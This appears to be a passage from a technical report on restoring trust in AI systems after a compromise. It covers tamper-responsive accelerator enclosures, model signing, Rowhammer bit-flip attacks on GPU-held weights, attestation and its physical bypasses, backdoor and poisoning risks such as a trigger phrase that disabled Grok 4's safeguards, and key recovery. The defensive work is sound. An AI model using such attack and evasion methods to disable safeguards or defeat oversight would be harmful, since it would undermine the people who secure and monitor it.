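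The prototype, which used an ordinary ARM processor, checked 192 kilobytes of memory in about 10 seconds with 500 passes. It detected single-instruction malware with almost no misses and few false alarms. The verifier must possess the device and know how long the calculation should take. The tested memory was also about 400,000 times smaller than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

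*The Lazarus Effect* points out that earlier schemes with secure erasure cannot force a device to run the recovery code. If a device doesn't respond, the owner knows something is wrong but has to send a technician, which dominance was meant to avoid.

### What AI servers and accelerators offer

Data-centre servers already have something close to dominance. Many contain a management controller, a small second computer with its own operating system and often its own network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server and install software whatever state the main processor is in. Xu and colleagues considered this effective for servers but too expensive for small devices. They also note that the controller runs a lot of software, all of which has to be trusted. An attacker who takes over the controller has the owner's power to reinstall the machine and can use it to put malware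 back after every repair.

Manufacturers have begun to build recovery into embedded chips. According to NXP's *Cyber Resilience*, a recovery module in a chip's root of trust can let an administrator manage a device remotely even if its operating system has been erased. This is a vendor's description and includes no test results.

AI models mostly run on *accelerators*, specialised processors with their own memory and firmware. Current accelerators such as the H100 check the signature on their firmware when they start. The H100 can also encrypt the data it exchanges with the rest of the server, which protects the data from a compromised host but does not repair the host.

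*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a more ambitious proposal for accelerators, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. FlexHEG's main purpose is to let countries or companies that distrust each other verify and enforce agreements about AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The attacker may therefore be the chip's owner, who can physically tamper with it in a laboratory. CIDER and Lazarus exclude physical attacks.

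In the proposed design, each accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a separate *secure processor* that can inspect, encrypt or block everything going in and out. A fine conductor winds through the enclosure's walls. Drilling or cutting into them would change the conductor's electrical properties, which sensors would detect. A battery keeps the sensors running when the external power is off, and losing the battery also counts as tampering.

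The enclosure responds to tampering by erasing the secret keys inside, so the intruder can't read encrypted data such as model weights. It also permanently disables the accelerator. One method is to spread thousands or millions of one-time switches through the chip, with capacitors holding enough energy to trip them all. The owner then has to replace the accelerator and load its data from somewhere else. A false alarm would do the same damage, and an attacker who could trigger the sensors remotely might destroy accelerators in large numbers. Petrie and colleagues list both as problems that designers still have to solve.

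For software attacks, FlexHEG has a milder mechanism that resembles CIDER's tickets. The secure processor needs a new signed licence at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and each licence sets the oldest firmware version allowed. If the licence expires or the firmware is too old, the secure processor blocks the accelerator until the operator installs a new licence or newer firmware. An operator could ignore an urgent update for up to three months. A shorter period would reduce this delay but create more work for operators. Each update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, so that no single party could impose rules on everyone. How to recover from a faulty update without weakening security was still an open question.

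Parts of this technology already exist. Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for more than 20 years to protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys, and IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified to FIPS 140-3 level 4, the highest US rating for physical security. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that carrying 700 watts from a chip through 2 centimetres of copper would leave the chip about 42 °C hotter than the outside.

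In August 2024, the complete FlexHEG system was only a design. A team was building a proof of concept from standard components for under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues could not determine whether a government's specialists could open the best existing enclosures undetected, or at what cost per chip.

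## Detecting tampering with signatures, attestation and proofs of computation

A forced reset puts the owner's software back in control of a machine. The owner and anyone else who relies on the machine still need evidence that the right model loaded and that nobody has altered it since. A signature on the model's files gives the weakest evidence, because it covers only the files and only at the moment somebody checks them. Attestation adds a signed statement from the hardware about what the machine loaded. Proofs of computation can give stronger evidence, because the checker does not have to trust the machine that did the work.

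### Signing model files

A model usually comes as a set of files, including the weights, the settings and a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing the whole set together. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Anyone with the public key can then recompute the hashes and detect a changed file. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, and IBM gives users of its Granite models a command that checks both the signature and the signer's identity.

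A thief with the signing key could sign a tampered model, so it helps to have no long-lived key to steal. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes Sigstore's signing service, which checks the training program's identity and gives it a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a *transparency log*, a record of every signing. Sigstore presents the log as protection against rogue insiders who might release a model in the company's name. The log can expose such a release but not prevent it, so someone at the company has to watch it.

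The website that distributes a model can check the signature at upload, and users can check it again or trust the website. Google (2025) recommends checking before every use, including when a developer deploys the model or trains it further. Checking large files takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters. Their system hashes the model on the GPU while it loads. It divides the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor, fast enough to check a model every time it loads. They cite an intern's sabotage of ByteDance's internal models as one reason to check repeatedly.

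Many people run a *quantised* version of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. A quantised version stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and a third party usually makes it. The third party can sign the new file, but the signature only identifies who made it. To check that the conversion was faithful, somebody has to repeat it and compare the results.

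In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything an outsider needs to repeat the conversion exactly. The missing information was always the build environment (details such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings), for which GGUF has no field.

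The conversions can often be repeated once the missing details are known, so the problem is mostly incomplete records. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After they added two undisclosed settings, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and 5 of 8 on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

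### Weights that change in memory

A model can change after it passes its check at loading. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory, and an attacker can flip bits deliberately with *Rowhammer*, a technique that accesses some memory cells so often that their neighbours lose charge. The attacker doesn't need write access to the neighbouring cells. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.

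*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. According to the GPUHammer website, a single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Error correction slows AI models by up to 10% on the GPU the team tested.

Error correction stopped the early attacks, but it is no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with error correction off and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. When they turned error correction on for one of the four, the RTX A6000, they could still crash it about once an hour, and a program without special privileges could still take control of the whole machine. In rare cases, three bits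 flipped together and error correction wrongly corrected the data without raising an alarm.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA responded with a security notice on 21 August 2026. The notice recommends combining error correction with memory isolation, watching the error counts and restricting untrusted programs. Lin and colleagues also advise against sharing one GPU between customers who don't trust each other, and say a complete fix needs new hardware. Neither they nor NVIDIA saw bit flips in the high-bandwidth memory they tested, the kind that most data-centre AI chips use.

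The damage depends greatly on which bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below the accuracy of random guessing, while the altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found more variation. In each of three language models, they used five methods to pick 64 bits each that seemed likely to cause damage, and simulated flipping each bit separately. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits picked by one method cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test by at least half. In Gemma-2-2B, only 3 of the 320 bits picked across the five methods did. Some flips barely affected accuracy but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, so a test that records only the score could miss them.

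An attacker may also want the model to keep working. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which 5 to 25 bit flips disabled a model's safeguards. The paper's system detects flips by running a fixed test input through the model after each user request and comparing the numbers in the last layer with a stored reference. A flip in an early layer usually spreads through the later ones and changes those numbers. With a test input of about 200 tokens, the system caught more than 97% of 500,000 random single-bit flips in a small Llama model, and it slowed the tested models by 1% to 7.7%.

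LM-Fix can also repair the weights without reloading the whole model. It compares each layer's output with a reference to find the damaged layer. It then runs more test inputs to locate the rows and columns that contain the errors, and solves a set of linear equations to recover the original weights. The repair handles up to 50 damaged weights per layer and is more than 100 times faster than a full reload. LM-Fix uses extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size.

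Two assumptions limit the protection. The first is that the attacker can't reach the stored references, because otherwise they could change them to match the damaged weights. The second is that Rowhammer is slow. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that owners could therefore run the test less often, and they cite an experiment in which one useful flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. That argument is out of date, because The Next Web reports that GPUThor took over a machine in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

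Bit flips can also affect the server's working memory. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed and may share them between users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a checksum, a short fingerprint that the server checks before it reuses these results. The checksum misses a bit that flips after the check but before the GPU reads the data. The maintainers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, declined the patch in April 2026 because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

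### Remote attestation

Signatures don't tell a distant observer what a machine is running, because a compromised machine can claim to have checked them. In *remote attestation*, protected hardware makes the statement instead. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. With some detail from common practice, it works as follows:

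1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before launching it. These hashes are called *measurements*. Later layers cannot alter the measurements already taken.
2. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a nonce.
3. The protected hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with an *attestation key*, which ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to genuine hardware. It also checks the nonce.
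5. The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of approved software, and passes its verdict to whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine.

Attestation is useful after a system is restored and before it receives new keys. The wholesale company could keep the invoice agent's new accounting keys on a separate server that releases them only to a machine with an acceptable report. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, where a manufacturer sends the key to an encrypted AI model only after the device passes attestation. They also describe a watchdog timer that resets a machine when it stops receiving recent, favourable attestation results. Unlike CIDER's timer, this one does not rely on the owner to notice the compromise.

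An attestation report can be out of date as soon as the hardware signs it. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may date from startup. If an attacker exploits a running program without changing its file, or flips a bit in the loaded weights, the next report will look the same. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that there is always some gap between the measurements and the system's current state, and let the verifier decide how old a report it will accept.

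The report also covers only part of an AI agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of trusted execution environments for agents, describes a typical protected region that contains the agent's core program, its local memory and its keys. External storage, document search and external tools remain wholly or partly outside it. NVIDIA's H100 can extend the region to the GPU, which holds the weights during use. Even inside the region, the hardware neither prevents nor detects a false note that the agent itself writes, because the approved program made the change.

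### Restoring trust after a flaw in the attesting hardware

Attestation hardware can have flaws too. If a firmware bug lets attackers copy a chip's attestation key, they can still sign false reports after the manufacturer fixes the bug, including reports that an unpatched machine has the fix. The chip also needs a new key that the attackers can't work out from the old one.

Vendors call the solution *TCB recovery*. The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, is everything that has to work correctly for the security guarantee to hold, here mainly the processor and its firmware. The chip calculates its attestation key from a permanent hardware secret and the version number of its firmware. Patched firmware has a higher version number, so the chip produces a different key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the new key and lists the old version as out of date. Verifiers then stop accepting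 reports signed with the old key. A machine that still runs the old firmware can't calculate the new key, so it can't sign reports as a patched machine.

The machine's owner can therefore restore trust without replacing the chip, as long as the hardware secret never leaked. An attacker who has that secret can calculate the key for every future version. The owner also has to replace any passwords and keys that the machine handled while it was vulnerable.

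### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Three attacks in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, broke this protection on server processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory, which requires physical access to the machine. According to Intel, WireTap only observed the encrypted data passing through, whereas Battering RAM interfered actively and could read and write protected memory.

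*TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with the highest trust status, and could use it to sign false reports about any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation using a report from a different machine, while their own GPU ran programs without any protection.

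TCB recovery does not help here. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can learn to recognise values. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that an update to the processor's internal code cannot change this. If a machine received a new key, an attacker could extract it with the same equipment.

In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel repeats its position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD takes the same view and plans no fix. Some services that rely on attestation have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only individual processors from a list. These measures reduce the risk, but they bring back the need to trust whoever runs the building.

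How much this matters depends on who has the hardware. It matters little to a company whose servers are in its own locked data centre. Attestation is much weaker evidence when a machine is rented from a stranger, or when an AI developer wants to prove something to a rival while keeping the chips on its own premises. Petrie and colleagues designed the FlexHEG enclosure for the second case.

Some attacks require no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) announcement describes a paper showing that a malicious cloud operator can infer sensitive data from a protected virtual machine by observing timing and shared processor resources. Intel replied that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this if each developer follows the company's guidance, a remedy that isn't available for the physical attacks.

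### Proving an output without trusting the machine

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference lets someone verify that a particular model produced a particular output without seeing the weights or trusting the machine. The model's owner publishes a *commitment*, a short value, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. The prover, who runs the model, rewrites its calculation as a large system of equations over whole numbers and produces a short proof that the output satisfies these equations with the committed weights. If anyone has changed the weights or skipped part of the calculation, producing a proof that passes is computationally infeasible.

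Generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The largest models in use have many times more parameters. If the invoice agent called its model 20 times to process one invoice, proving every call at that speed would take about five hours. IFP, a US think tank, considers such methods still far too computationally demanding for AI and argues for building verification into the hardware. That would take much less computation, but verification would again depend on hardware, which physical attacks can exploit.

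An owner could save time by requiring proofs for only a few outputs, such as those that lead to large payments. The prover shouldn't know in advance which outputs the owner will choose, or a compromised machine could use the approved model only for those. Even proofs for every output cover only the model's calculation, so they remain valid if an attacker alters a payment order after the model has produced it.

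### Re-running parts of a training run

During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with until the run ends. If an attacker altered them partway through, the company might sign the final file as genuine.

The company can instead record enough to repeat the run in parts. At regular intervals it saves a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training, and stores its hash where the training machines can't change it. It also records the code, the order of the training data and the starting values of the random number generators. A verifier loads one checkpoint on a separate machine, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the hash of the result with the stored one. Each segment must start from the exact checkpoint that ended the previous one, or an attacker could change the weights in between.

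Repeating everything would double the cost of training, so the verifier picks segments at random. If an attacker tampered with a share *f* of the segments and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Suppose the run has 1,000 segments. If the attacker altered 50, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting the tampering by repeating 59 segments at random. If the attacker altered only one, the verifier has to repeat 950 for the same chance. Random checks are therefore much better at finding persistent interference than at finding one brief change.

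The comparison works only if untampered runs give identical results, and on GPUs they often don't. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds after each addition, the last digits can differ. The paper on shared cache blocks reports 210 runs with no injected errors, in which recomputed blocks sometimes differed slightly from the originals. During training, small differences can grow with each step.

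A verifier could accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide tampering within them. Liu and Tsai measured a similar problem in quantised files. When they allowed for normal variation between build environments, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and a targeted change evaded their statistical test. Making the calculation repeatable is safer. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and recorded how the original run had rounded borderline values. This gave exact copies on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but only for small models of up to 117 million parameters.

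An easier check uses data that developers already have. Banerjee, a researcher on AI integrity, says they routinely record a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, at every checkpoint. If somebody adds random noise to the weights, the loss jumps. This check would catch crude sabotage, but a backdoor that affects only a few inputs might hardly change the loss. Banerjee also suspects that some developers work too fast to check the loss for signs of tampering.

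### When the approved model is harmful

All these checks compare a model or a calculation with something the owner has approved, so they can show that the approved model ran but not that it was benign. Google says signing protects users on the assumption that nobody had compromised the training infrastructure. Liu and Tsai note that if the original weights are malicious, repeating the conversion exactly will reproduce the malicious file. Repeating a training run on poisoned data likewise reproduces the poisoned model.

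Banerjee describes how a model can be compromised without any intrusion. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X that included many attempts by one well-known user to disable AI safeguards. Afterwards, a short prompt containing that user's name was enough to switch off Grok 4's safeguards. This appears to have been an accident, but an attacker could plant such posts on purpose. A signature on the model's weights would still have been valid, and a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that the unsafe answers came from the right model.

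A signed record of the training data would at least give investigators something to search. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and looking for misbehaviour, which could reveal a backdoor and the phrase that triggers it. This would take a lot of compute, and it works only if the attacker could not remove the evidence from the stored data. It may also fail if the full trigger never appears in the data, and in theory some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test.

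### Behavioural alarms and false positives

An owner can also monitor a system and raise an alarm at unusual behaviour, such as a payment to a new account, a sudden change in an agent's notes or a rise in corrected memory errors. This monitoring can reveal harm from an approved model, which checking a hash cannot. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and real attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity.

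Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 changes to their stored state each day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Changes per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Although the detector is right 99% of the time, only about one in 1,000 of its alerts is real. This is the *base-rate problem*. If a person needed one minute per alert, checking a day's alerts would take about 167 hours. Catching the last 1% of malicious changes would barely change these figures. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless changes to about 1 in 100,000. Detectors that monitor an agent's memory files from the operating system have the same problem.

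False alarms are especially harmful if the response is automatic. A system that restored an earlier state after every alert would needlessly erase legitimate work 10,000 times a day. Such a detector is safer if it triggers a mild response that the owner can easily reverse, such as delaying a payment until somebody has confirmed the account. A mismatched hash on a file that should never change is much stronger evidence of tampering, and can reasonably trigger an automatic reload.

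Combining detectors also helps. If the company acted only when two equally good detectors both raised an alarm, there would be about 100 false alerts a day and still nearly 10 real ones, assuming the detectors' mistakes were independent. They rarely are, because the same unusual but legitimate event, such as a supplier changing banks, can set off both.

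## Replacing stolen keys and locking the attacker out

An attacker who has copied a machine's keys can still use them after the owner resets the machine and checks its software. The owner can issue new keys, but everyone else needs a way to verify that a new key comes from the owner. If the owner proves this with a secret that the attacker has also copied, the attacker can use the same secret to pass off their own key as the owner's.

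*Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants to talk to her bank when an attacker knows the bank's long-term private key. The attacker can do every calculation the bank would and pick new random numbers where the bank would, so Alice cannot tell from the messages which one she is talking to. Cryptographers' formal definitions of security used to exclude this situation as hopeless for that reason.

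### What post-compromise security means

In 2016, Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and Luke Garratt showed that secure communication is sometimes possible after a compromise. They defined a protocol between two parties, Alice and Bob, as having *post-compromise security* if Alice has some guarantee about her communication with Bob even after an attacker has compromised Bob's secrets. The guarantee depends on whether the attacker could only use Bob's key or could also copy it.

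In a *weak compromise*, the attacker can use the key for a while but never learns it. This can happen when Bob keeps his key in a *hardware security module*, a device that signs messages on request without revealing the key. Whether Bob is safe once the attacker loses access to the module depends on the protocol. Suppose Bob proves his identity by signing a fresh public number. An attacker with an hour's access can have the module sign a number of the attacker's choosing, save the signature, and use it to impersonate Bob months later. To prevent this, Alice can send a nonce that Bob has to include in what he signs. The attacker can't predict the nonce, so impersonating Bob requires access to the module after Alice sends it.

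Garratt found the same weakness in OPTLS, a design proposed for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. To save time, an OPTLS server could sign a temporary key once and use it for many connections. An attacker with brief access to the signing key could sign their own temporary key and keep using it to impersonate the server.

In a *total compromise*, the attacker learns the long-term key itself. No protocol can recover from this if it starts every conversation from only the long-term keys and public information. But Alice and Bob can store a secret from each conversation and mix it into the keys for the next one. An attacker who misses a single exchange then lacks a secret needed to compute any later key.

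Storing a shared secret creates a new problem, because Alice and Bob can end up with different versions of it. If Bob updates his copy and his reply to Alice gets lost, they can no longer communicate. Garratt proves that every one-round protocol that recovers from total compromise has this flaw, so an attacker who briefly controls the network can cut Alice and Bob off permanently. His own design adds a third message, and Bob keeps his old secret until that message confirms that Alice has the new one.

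### One step of the ratchet

The best-known protocol of this kind is the *Double Ratchet*, which Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages use. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) gives the current specification. The protocol recovers from a compromise through the *Diffie-Hellman exchange*, in which two people derive a shared secret from numbers they send in the open.

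A small example uses the number 5 and remainders after division by 23. Bob's secret number is 3, so his public number is the remainder of 5³ = 125, which is 10.

1. An attacker copies everything on Bob's phone, including his secret number and the encryption keys he currently shares with Alice.
2. Alice's phone picks a new secret number, 9, and sends the matching public number, 11, with her next message. Alice computes 10⁹ and Bob computes 11³, and both get 20. The attacker also has Bob's 3, so the attacker gets 20 too and can read the message.
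3. On receiving Alice's number, Bob's phone replaces 3 with a new random secret, 13, whose public number is 21. It computes 11¹³, which gives 17, and mixes this into the stored keys. It then encrypts Bob's reply with the result and sends 21 along with it.
4. Alice computes 21⁹, also gets 17, and can read the reply. The attacker has seen 11 and 21 but knows neither 9 nor 13, and so cannot compute 17.

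With numbers this small, the attacker could try every possibility. Real systems use elliptic curves, on which nobody can feasibly work back from a public value to the secret.

Recovery depends on the new random number in step 3. The Double Ratchet also changes the key after every message by putting it through a fixed function. This protects earlier messages because nobody can run the function backwards, but an attacker with the current key can run it forwards to compute the later keys, just as Alice does. Perrin and colleagues warn that recovery also fails if the attacker has altered the phone's random number generator to make new secrets predictable.

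Recovery also depends on the attacker leaving at least one exchange alone. In step 3, an attacker who controlled the network could replace Bob's 21 with another number and share a key with Alice in his place. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to do the same to Alice's messages and relay everything between them. *Efficient Post-Compromise Security Beyond One Group* (Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok, 2019) points out that the attacker has to interfere with all of the victim's communications and can't stop without risking discovery. This makes stolen keys much less useful for mass surveillance, but an attacker with a single valuable target might make the effort.

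An update may repair only the channel that carries it. Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok give the example of a chief executive who sends an update to a group containing the whole company after an attacker has compromised her account. If the group consists of separate channels between pairs of people, the attacker can no longer impersonate her to any employee. In two designs for large groups that existed in 2019, which used one shared key per group, the update repaired only that group. The attacker could still start a new group with the same employees and impersonate her there. An AI agent that deals with twenty services could have the same problem if it renewed its keys with only one of them.

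### Why recovering lost state lets the attacker back in

If Bob's phone breaks and he restores it from a month-old backup, it has last month's ratchet keys while Alice's has today's, so neither can read the other's messages. Messaging apps solve this by letting Bob's phone use his long-term identity key to start a new *session*, a separate run of the ratchet. But an attacker who has copied the identity key can also start a new session as Bob, even if the ratchet has already shut the attacker out of the old one.

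In *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems*, Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024) show that better engineering cannot remove this conflict. They call a system *resilient* if an honest user can always continue after losing the session keys. They call post-compromise security *full* if the whole conversation becomes secure again after an attacker has copied both the session keys and the identity key. A resilient system cannot have full post-compromise security, because the attacker also has everything an honest user needs to recover.

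They used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to construct successful attacks on three ways of managing sessions. The general conclusion does not rest only on those three cases, since any resilient system has to let the user start again from the identity key. They also consider several ways out:

- The user could replace the identity key regularly. Something else, such as an account password, would then have to authorise the replacement, and an attacker could copy that instead.
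- Each session could pass a secret token to the next, and only the holder of the token could start a session. A user who lost the token would then be locked out, so the system would not be resilient.
- A trusted third party could store the token. A user who had lost everything else would have to request it with the identity key, and so could the attacker.

Signal makes the attacker's work easier than it has to be by keeping many old sessions. It stores up to 40 for each pair of devices so that it can still read messages that arrive late. When a message arrives in an old session, the app makes that session the current one again, so an attacker who copied its keys can bring it back by sending a message. In 2022, Signal's Android app started a new session every hour, so 40 sessions covered about 40 hours of delayed messages. By November 2024 it no longer started sessions hourly, and Cremers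 and colleagues attribute the number 40 to old code that nobody had changed.

They recommend keeping only two sessions. The app should send messages only in the newer one and use the older one only to receive messages already on their way. It should delete the older session after a set time. It should show late messages where they belong in the conversation and highlight them, so that users notice if an attacker inserts one. If the app kept just one session and Alice and Bob both started one at the same moment, each would discard their own and adopt the other's, and neither could read what the other sent next.

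A Tamarin proof shows that, under this policy, the whole conversation recovers if the attacker copied the session keys but not the identity key. The policy improves on Signal's practice and makes it worthwhile to store the identity key more securely than the other keys. It does not help once the attacker also has the identity key.

Detecting the attacker instead is also difficult. An intruder using stolen keys and an honest user with a restored backup both send messages with outdated counters, so a detector would raise false alarms when users restore backups. Even after a correct alarm, Alice would not know which sender was Bob and would have to check with him another way, such as in person. Cremers and colleagues think this may suit high-security users but is unrealistic for most messaging systems.

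### Renewing shares of a secret that cannot change

Some secrets are hard to replace. A company may have encrypted years of records with one master key, or millions of devices may accept updates signed with one signing key. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a way to protect such secrets. It builds on *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces called shares and stores them on different servers. Anyone with enough shares can reconstruct the secret, but someone with fewer learns nothing about it.

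An attacker who breaks into one server this year and another next year might still collect enough shares. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, the servers therefore regularly replace all the shares without changing the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three servers can reconstruct it. All calculations use remainders after division by 11. The owner picks a random line that has the value 7 at zero, such as *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, and gives servers 1, 2 and 3 the shares *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). To renew the shares, each server adds the matching value of a second random line through the origin, here *g*(*x*) = 4*x*.

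| Server | Old share | Value added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Two points determine a line, so servers 1 and 2 can find its value at zero by doubling share 1 and subtracting share 2. The old shares give 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The new shares give 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, and adding 11 gives 7 again. An attacker who stole server 1's old share and server 2's new share gets 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is wrong. The attacker can't correct the error. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one choice of *g* would have produced the two stolen shares, so they don't narrow down the secret.

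No single server may choose *g*, because an attacker who controlled that server could use *g* to convert old shares into new ones. So each server picks its own random line through zero and secretly sends every other server that server's value on the line. Each server then adds up the values it has received. *Pivot* (2026), a cryptographic proposal that uses the same method, notes that one honest contribution is enough to make the sum unpredictable to the attacker. A compromised server could try to destroy the secret by using a line that doesn't pass through zero. To prevent this, each server publishes values that let the others check its line without learning it. The honest servers ignore a cheater's contribution and alert the administrators.

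The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer servers in each period than it takes to reconstruct the secret, and compromised servers are always a minority. If the attacker controls a server during a renewal, that server counts as compromised in both the period before and the period after. Honest servers must erase their old shares, or a later intruder could find them. Under these conditions, if the servers renew their shares weekly, an attacker who would otherwise have five years to break into enough of them has only one week.

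The servers also need to renew the keys they use to recognise each other. In Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, each server announces a new public key and signs it with its old private key. An attacker who has the old private key can sign and announce a different public key. Since the real server also makes an announcement, everyone sees two validly signed keys for the same server, which proves that somebody compromised it. The administrators then restart the server, which makes a new key pair, and install its new public key on the other servers. The protocol can expose a stolen key automatically, but it relies on the administrators to decide which machine is genuine.

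Herzberg and colleagues suggested combining share renewal with *threshold signatures*, in which several servers sign a message together without assembling the whole key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) proposes a threshold version of a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Keys that decrypt model weights

AI companies can already buy systems that control which machines may decrypt a model. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model provider delivers encrypted weights to a customer's data centre. A key-release service gives the decryption key only to machines whose attestation reports match the provider's policy. Fortanix (2026) sells a product that releases keys this way.

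NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats this arrangement does not protect against, including physical attacks, flaws in the program that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Proactive secret sharing could reduce the last risk. The provider could divide the decryption key among servers with different administrators and renew the shares regularly, so that no single administrator could release the key. This is a possible extension of the 1995 scheme, not a description of either company's product.

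It would make sense to split only the key into shares, not the weights. *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* explains that renewing shares takes a lot of computation and communication, which is acceptable for a key but burdensome for large amounts of data. A key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights of a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes.

Unlike a signing key in a threshold scheme, the decryption key normally has to be whole on the machine that decrypts the weights. If it leaks, renewing the shares doesn't help, because the new shares still add up to the leaked key. The provider has to choose a new key and encrypt the weights again. Changing the key doesn't affect machines that are already running the model. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, and after it the machine has the decrypted weights in its protected memory. To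 withdraw access, the provider also has to get the machine shut down.

Some chips also don't support this protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1, 2026) reported that Google's TPUs, one of the chip families Anthropic uses to run its models, did not yet support it. If a developer runs the same weights on several kinds of chip, an attacker can target the least secure one.

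### Short-lived credentials for agents

Many AI agents use other systems with keys that work until somebody revokes them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents like other automated programs, using existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to grant limited access to an account. Agents would receive credentials that soon expire. TechStackups explains that this largely avoids the difficulty of revoking credentials everywhere, because a stolen copy soon stops working. The system that issues the credentials could also require attestation before issuing them.

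The underlying standards are widely used, but the recommendations for agents are still a proposal. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor in September 2026.

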